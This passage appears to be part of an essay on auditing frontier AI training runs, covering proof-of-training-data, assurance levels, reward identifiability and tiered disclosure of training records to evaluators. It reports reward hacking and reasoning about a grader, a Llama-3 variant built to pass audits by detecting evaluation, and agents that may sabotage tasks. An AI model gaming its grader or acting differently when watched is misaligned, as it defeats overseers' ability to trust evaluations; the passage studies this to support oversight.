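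Proof-of-training-data is meant to show which data produced a model. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud had the developer commit in advance to the random seed that helps determine the order of the data. They also checked whether each checkpoint did better on the data that the developer claimed to have just used. A model temporarily does better on examples it has just trained on, so the claim is suspect if there is no such improvement. Their tests caught every attack then known from proof-of-learning research. That is encouraging, but proof-of-learning also looked secure until somebody attacked it, and a small amount of undisclosed data would be harder to notice.

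No one appears to have published a demonstration of either proof on a frontier model's reinforcement learning. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), got identical results on different types of graphics processor, which removes the need to accept near matches, but their largest model had 117 million parameters. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle show that a developer followed a training procedure without revealing the data, but proving each step still takes far more computation than the training itself. Hashing logs already takes little enough computation for any developer to do it, and evaluators could repeat short stretches of training on the developer's own machines if the developer let them.

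### What an auditor may claim

An audit therefore has to state how much it takes on trust. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. The last column of the table imagines what an auditor could claim about a training log at each level:

| Level | Basis for the audit | Status in January 2026 | Possible claim about a training log |
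|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on the company's information, mainly about one system | Peak of current practice, proposed as the baseline | "If the log is accurate, reward hacking fell during training" |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, more attention to risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers | "We checked parts of the log and how the company keeps it" |
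| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and a fuller view of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible | "We verified the log independently, apart from these stated assumptions" |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible | "The company has not materially deceived us about its training" |

Although the OpenAI investigation looked at one incident and was not an audit of the company, it shows how mixed the evidence can be. The investigators measured for themselves how complete their transcripts were, but for 26 June to 6 July they relied on OpenAI's statement that they were missing no critical steps. They could not have made the claim in the last row.

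A report can be wrong even when nobody intends to deceive. Anthropic disclosed the error that exposed its models' reasoning to the reward code, but only after it had affected several models. Before anybody noticed, staff could have told an auditor in good faith that the code never received the reasoning. To catch such an error, an auditor has to inspect what the code receives.

Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to include the conditions under which it is valid, and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. For example, a finding that no reward code has access to a model's reasoning would need to be rechecked as soon as the developer added another training environment.

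## What to show evaluators and what to publish

Every check on a developer's training costs the developer something, whether staff time, secrecy or the risk of an embarrassing finding. A developer can reasonably ask why outsiders need to see how an agent learned when they could just test the result. The case for showing them has four premises:

1. Evaluators have to judge behaviour that they cannot test.
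2. The course of training contains information that the final behaviour does not.
3. Evaluators can understand that information.
4. Its use to them outweighs the cost of providing it.

If all four are true, developers should show evaluators how their agents learned. Publishing the same material needs a further argument, because the public may understand less of it and published secrets cannot be made secret again.

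### Is it enough to test the finished model?

The main objection to the claim about untestable behaviour is that testing the final model is enough. The public uses that model, not its earlier checkpoints, and an evaluator who wants more certainty can run more tests, make them more realistic and monitor the model after release. The objection is largely right for dangerous capabilities.

Test results are less convincing for rare behaviour. If a coding agent sabotages none of 10,000 test tasks, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.03%. At a million real tasks a day, that could still mean up to about 300 sabotaged tasks daily. Even this limit holds only if the test tasks resemble the real ones. Apollo Research also argues that models acting as autonomous agents are fundamentally harder to predict and verify because they choose their own strategies.

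*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and argues that no number of tests is enough if evaluators see only inputs and outputs. To demonstrate this, researchers built a version of Llama-3, an openly available language model, that matched a well-behaved model in standard audits but followed a different policy elsewhere. The model relied on explicit signs that it was being evaluated, so the demonstration shows that such a model can exist, not that ordinary training produces one. The paper's preferred remedy is to examine the model's internal state. An evaluator could do that with the finished model, so the result does not by itself show that evaluators need the training history.

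### Two robots with different rewards

A thought experiment can help test whether the training history adds anything. Two cleaning robots behave identically in every test an evaluator can run. During training, robot A earned a reward of 0.5 for each patch of dirt it removed, and robot B earned 0.5 whenever a ceiling camera stopped detecting a patch. No training or test room had a rug to hide dirt under, so cleaning a patch was the only way to make the camera stop detecting it.

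Now both robots go to a house where a rug lies next to the dirt. Cleaning the dirt takes four moves, and dragging the rug over it takes two. With a discount factor of 0.95, robot B's discounted reward is 0.43 for cleaning the dirt (0.5 × 0.95³) and 0.48 for covering it (0.5 × 0.95). The test results alone give an evaluator no reason to treat the robots differently, but an evaluator who has read the two reward descriptions knows to put a rug in the test room.

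The difference in rewards doesn't prove that robot B will hide the dirt. The robot has never encountered a rug and may just have learned to clean. The training record helps the evaluator choose a better test, but the evaluator still has to run it to find out whether the robot hides dirt.

Some differences in reward make no difference to behaviour at all. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that several rewards can fit the same behaviour equally well, even with unlimited data. One harmless kind of difference is potential shaping. The designers give every state a number Φ (phi) and add this amount to the reward for each move:

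γ Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

In the corridor from earlier, the rewards for the three moves were 0, 0 and 1, with no discounting. If Φ is 0 in A, 0.4 in B, 0.7 in C and 0 at the exit, the rewards become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The total is still 1, and the agent should still walk past a side door worth 0.3. An evaluator who concluded from the different rewards that the agents had different aims would be wrong.

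A second kind of difference is harmless only while the environment stays the same. Suppose a move on a slippery floor takes the robot left or right with equal probability. One designer gives a reward of 1 either way, and another gives 2 for left and 0 for right. The average is 1 in both cases, so the best policy is the same. If the floor dries and the move always leads right, the averages become 1 and 0. The best policies may then differ, which no test on the slippery floor would have revealed.

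*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, in a given environment, two rewards produce the same policy exactly when they differ only in these two ways. The proof applies to an idealised agent that favours better actions but does not always choose the best one. A neural network that has learned imperfectly may not follow the policy its reward implies.

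The training history is useful when an agent will meet situations that the tests left out, as it almost always will outside a small grid environment. If two agents behaved the same in every possible situation, the people affected by them would not need to care how the agents had been rewarded.

The training history helps evaluators decide where to look, because nobody can yet read a large model's aims from its weights. In principle, an evaluator with full access to the final weights would not need the history, since those weights already determine everything the network will do.

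### Can evaluators understand what they get?

A frontier training run can produce tens of millions of rollouts, and an outsider who misreads them may raise a false alarm or give false reassurance. *We need 3rd party training run assessments* concedes that developers have much more context and expertise on their own runs than outsiders can feasibly gain.

Sampling solves part of the problem. If 15% of rollouts contain reasoning about the grader, a random sample of 1,000 will estimate that share to within about 2 percentage points, whether the run produced one million rollouts or 82 million. Talking to staff also helps. Charnock and colleagues point out in their paper on embedded assessments that the people who build safety systems know things that are never documented and can demonstrate a system step by step.

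Another answer is specialisation. Detecting scheming takes skills that product teams may not need, and an outside organisation can develop them once and use them at several companies. But evaluators need access to training records to learn how to read them, and developers hesitate to give access to people without that skill, so Apollo Research wants to begin with small joint projects. The claim that evaluators can understand the material is still partly a prediction that they will learn to.

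### When an opaque robot works better

More information can also make people do worse. *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey, 2023) proves that a robot and its human partner can sometimes both earn more reward if the robot doesn't reveal what it can do.

In their model, the person and the robot receive the same reward and act at the same time. The robot has a fixed type, either "capable" or "confused", which the person doesn't know. The person has a belief b, which gives a probability for each type, and updates it after every action by the robot. The value of being in state s with belief b is

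V(s, b) = r(s) + max Σ b(θᵢ) V(sᵢ′, bᵢ′)

Here r(s) is the immediate reward, b(θᵢ) is the probability that the robot is type i, and sᵢ′ and bᵢ′ are the next state and belief if it is. The maximum is over all combinations of an action for the person and an action for each type of robot. Because the formula includes the next belief, it balances what the person learns from a revealing action against the task reward lost by taking it. The robot is opaque if the person ends with the same belief whatever the robot's type.

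In the worked example, the person and the robot move together along a line from 0 to 2. Finishing at 0 earns a reward of 1, and finishing at 2 earns 2. They start at 0.6 and have five steps. In each step, the person can move them both by 0.2 in either direction or stay put, and the robot adds 0.1. A capable robot can go either way, but a confused one can only go left. At the start, the person believes there is a 20% chance that the robot is capable.

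With a capable robot, the pair can just reach 2 if both go right every time, since 0.6 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.1. With a confused robot, they would reach only 1.1 and earn nothing. Always trying to go right therefore has an expected reward of 0.4 (0.2 × 2), while going left earns 1 for certain. The optimal plan is for both types of robot to go left, so the person never finds out which type the robot was.

A person who learned instantly could do better. Both could start by going right, and the robot's first move would reveal its type. A capable robot would continue to 2, while a confused one would leave the pair at 0.7, with enough time to return to 0. The expected reward would be 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. The person in the example changes their belief too gradually for this to work. In simulations, Sagheb and colleagues found that opacity was optimal from fewer starting points when people learned faster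 or had more time.

In a test with real people, thirteen participants built block towers with a robot arm, which gained points for matching the person's choice of block and lost points otherwise. Participants identified the robot's type correctly 48% of the time when it was opaque and 75% when it was transparent, yet they scored higher with the opaque robot. Thirty people who shared control of a simulated car online also scored higher overall with an opaque partner. Neither group clearly preferred one kind of partner. The opaque arm chose the same blocks whatever its type, so it may have been easier to work with mainly because it was predictable.

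The result depends on assumptions that rarely fit an outside evaluation:

- **The person and the robot want the same thing.** A developer may want to release a model that an evaluator would delay.
- **The robot's type is fixed.** A learning agent changes, and the evaluator may need to know how.
- **The person learns only from the robot's actions.** Revealing the type therefore uses up moves, whereas a log or a checkpoint takes no time away from the agent's task.
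- **Knowing the type is useful only for the shared task.** For an evaluator, finding out the type is the task. Being right 48% of the time would be a failure, however tall the tower.

The objection is stronger when a teacher has only a few minutes with a robot. A signal that takes time to show or interpret could then do more harm than good, as happened when the iCub hesitated and people gave it negative feedback before it made correct choices.

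### Trade secrets, security and legal risk

The last premise is about the burden on developers, who worry most about trade secrets. *We need 3rd party training run assessments* distinguishes diffuse secrets, which are valuable only in bulk, from concentrated ones, which fit into a few sentences. A model's written reasoning is diffuse, because a competitor would need a great deal of it to train a copy. The developer can keep such data on its own machines and limit how much leaves. At a limit of 50 megabytes a day, copying 82 million rollouts of 4 kilobytes each would take about 18 years, but an evaluator could still take out 1,000 of them for a report on the first day.

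Download limits can't protect a secret small enough for an evaluator to remember, such as a small change to the learning rule. Developers have to rely on confidentiality agreements and restrictions on where evaluators work next. Charnock and colleagues give the example of some senior bank examiners in the United States, who must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. They argue that, with strong enough restrictions, evaluators could pose less risk than the developer's own employees, who may be free to join a competitor directly.

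Security is a separate concern, since even an honest evaluator can be hacked. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on 39 experts to identify seven categories of risk, including model theft, tampering, stolen login details and access that continues after an evaluation ends. Google supported the project, though the report also treats outside evaluation as essential. Hurel and colleagues recommend giving evaluators only the access their task requires, and only for a limited time. Working on site avoids sending login details over the internet, but evaluators may overhear things they were not meant to learn.

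Legal exposure is harder to remove. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that invites outsiders in may create evidence against itself, and while assessments are voluntary it can avoid that risk by refusing. Agreements can require evaluators to warn the developer about a court's request and to ask for confidential treatment. Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication. Such clauses would badly weaken the public evidence. If ten developers hosted assessments and the three with serious faults withdrew, readers would see only the seven favourable reports.

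Assessments also take up staff time, because somebody has to vet the evaluators, set up their computers and answer their questions. Standard contracts and a single contact person can reduce the work. Incidents are expensive too. OpenAI said the break-in at Hugging Face had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", although nobody knows whether an earlier assessment would have prevented the break-in.

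Each way of lowering these costs also takes something from the evaluator:

| Measure | Cost it lowers | What the evaluator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Bulk copying, overload, staff time | A good chance of finding rare behaviour |
| Reading on site | Leaks and stolen login details | Freedom to use their own tools and time |
| The developer runs the evaluator's tests | Exposure of training data | Quick follow-up, and certainty that the tests ran as intended |
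| Limited redaction | Publication of secrets | Readers' ability to check the removed parts |

A developer that doesn't share all its rollouts could partly make up for this by running an outside evaluator's grading instructions on them and returning the highest-scoring examples and those on which different graders disagreed most. The evaluator could then improve the instructions without seeing the rest of the data. Running somebody else's code carries a small risk, which the developer can reduce by scanning and isolating the code.

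### One training run and three audiences

The risks of disclosure depend on who receives the information. Brundage and colleagues argue that public transparency alone can't create well-founded trust, because many important details are legitimately confidential and require expertise to interpret. Charnock and colleagues' taxonomy of access sorts information into minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure. For training data, minimal disclosure includes the topics the developer excluded, substantial disclosure adds the proportion of data with dangerous uses, and comprehensive disclosure adds the methods used to select data and some ability to search it. Its lists don't cover rewards or reinforcement learning environments, which matter most for learning status.

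The following illustration is invented. It continues the example of a language model trained for 10,000 steps, in which reasoning about the grader rose from 2% of answers to 15% and fell back to 3%. The developer used 400 environments and added one with a faulty grader at step 4,600. It says it repaired the grader at step 7,000. The accredited evaluator works remotely under a confidentiality agreement, and the on-site assessor has employee-like access. (Accreditation for such auditors is still a proposal.)

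| Item | Public | Accredited evaluator | On-site assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | The aim of each group of tasks and what earned reward | A description of the reward in every environment | The reward code |
| Test results during training | A chart of six checkpoints with margins of error | The answers behind the chart, and the training reward | The developer's own internal results as well |
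| Checkpoints | None | Queries to any saved checkpoint, with its written reasoning | Internals, and permission to train copies further |
| Rollouts | Three edited examples | Random samples of 1,000 from chosen periods, read on the developer's machines | A search of all 82 million |
| Environments | How many had serious faults | Scores from the evaluator's own grading instructions | A random sample to test for loopholes |
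| Log of changes | Dates and effects of major changes | The full log with trade secrets removed | The complete log, and interviews with staff |

A hospital choosing a model can use the public summary of the training rewards to judge whether the developer trained it for anything like medical work. The evaluator uses the detailed descriptions of the rewards to decide what to test. Only the assessor can check whether those descriptions are accurate, because checking them requires the code. The developer withholds the code from everyone else because a competitor could copy it and later models might train on published grader code and learn its loopholes.

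**Test results.** The chart lets journalists, customers and regulators decide whether to ask the developer about the peak at 15%. Its six percentages reveal almost nothing about how to train a model, so there is little reason to keep them secret. The evaluator also needs the individual answers to decide whether the rise is real or comes from a badly designed test, and compares them with the developer's internal results to decide whether the chart leaves out anything important. Publishing those answers would make the test useless for later models.

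Evaluators query extra checkpoints to decide which period of training to investigate. The developer releases no checkpoints to the public, because an early one may lack safety training and the developer could never recall it. Evaluators examine the model's internals only on the developer's site, because even token probabilities can help an outsider work out the model's size and design. To decide whether a faulty training environment caused a rise in some behavior, evaluators train copies of the model with and without that environment.

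The evaluator's samples of rollouts are large enough to estimate how common the behaviour was before and after step 4,600. The assessor searches for anything too rare to appear in those samples and decides whether it warrants an alarm. Publishing all the rollouts would give competitors the bulk data they want. The three public examples help readers decide whether to worry about "reasoning about the grader", but they don't show how often it happened.

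**Environments.** The public count helps customers decide whether to ask for an independent review. The evaluator uses the scores to choose which environments to examine more closely, and the assessor tries to cheat in a random sample of environments to test whether the developer's checks before training are good enough. The environments themselves are expensive to build, and publishing them could leak their answers into other models' training data.

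**Log of changes.** The public log has two entries for this problem, which show that the developer added new coding tasks at step 4,600 and repaired the grader at step 7,000. Readers can use these entries to decide whether the developer has offered an explanation for the peak. The evaluator uses the fuller log to decide whether other changes could also explain it. The assessor asks staff why the repair took 2,400 steps and decides whether the developer responds to warnings quickly enough. The interviews stay confidential so that staff can speak freely.

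Brundage and colleagues would give the assessor's full report to the company's board, its executives and sometimes regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. Charnock and colleagues would let the developer remove narrowly defined sensitive information, but the evaluator would keep control of the text and state whether any removal affects the conclusions.

Suppose the assessor finds that at step 7,000 the developer also trained the model on examples of reasoning that never mention a grader. The fall to 3% may then mean only that the model stopped writing about graders. The developer could fairly ask to leave the description of those examples out of the public report, but the report would still have to warn readers that the 3% is not evidence that the problem went away.
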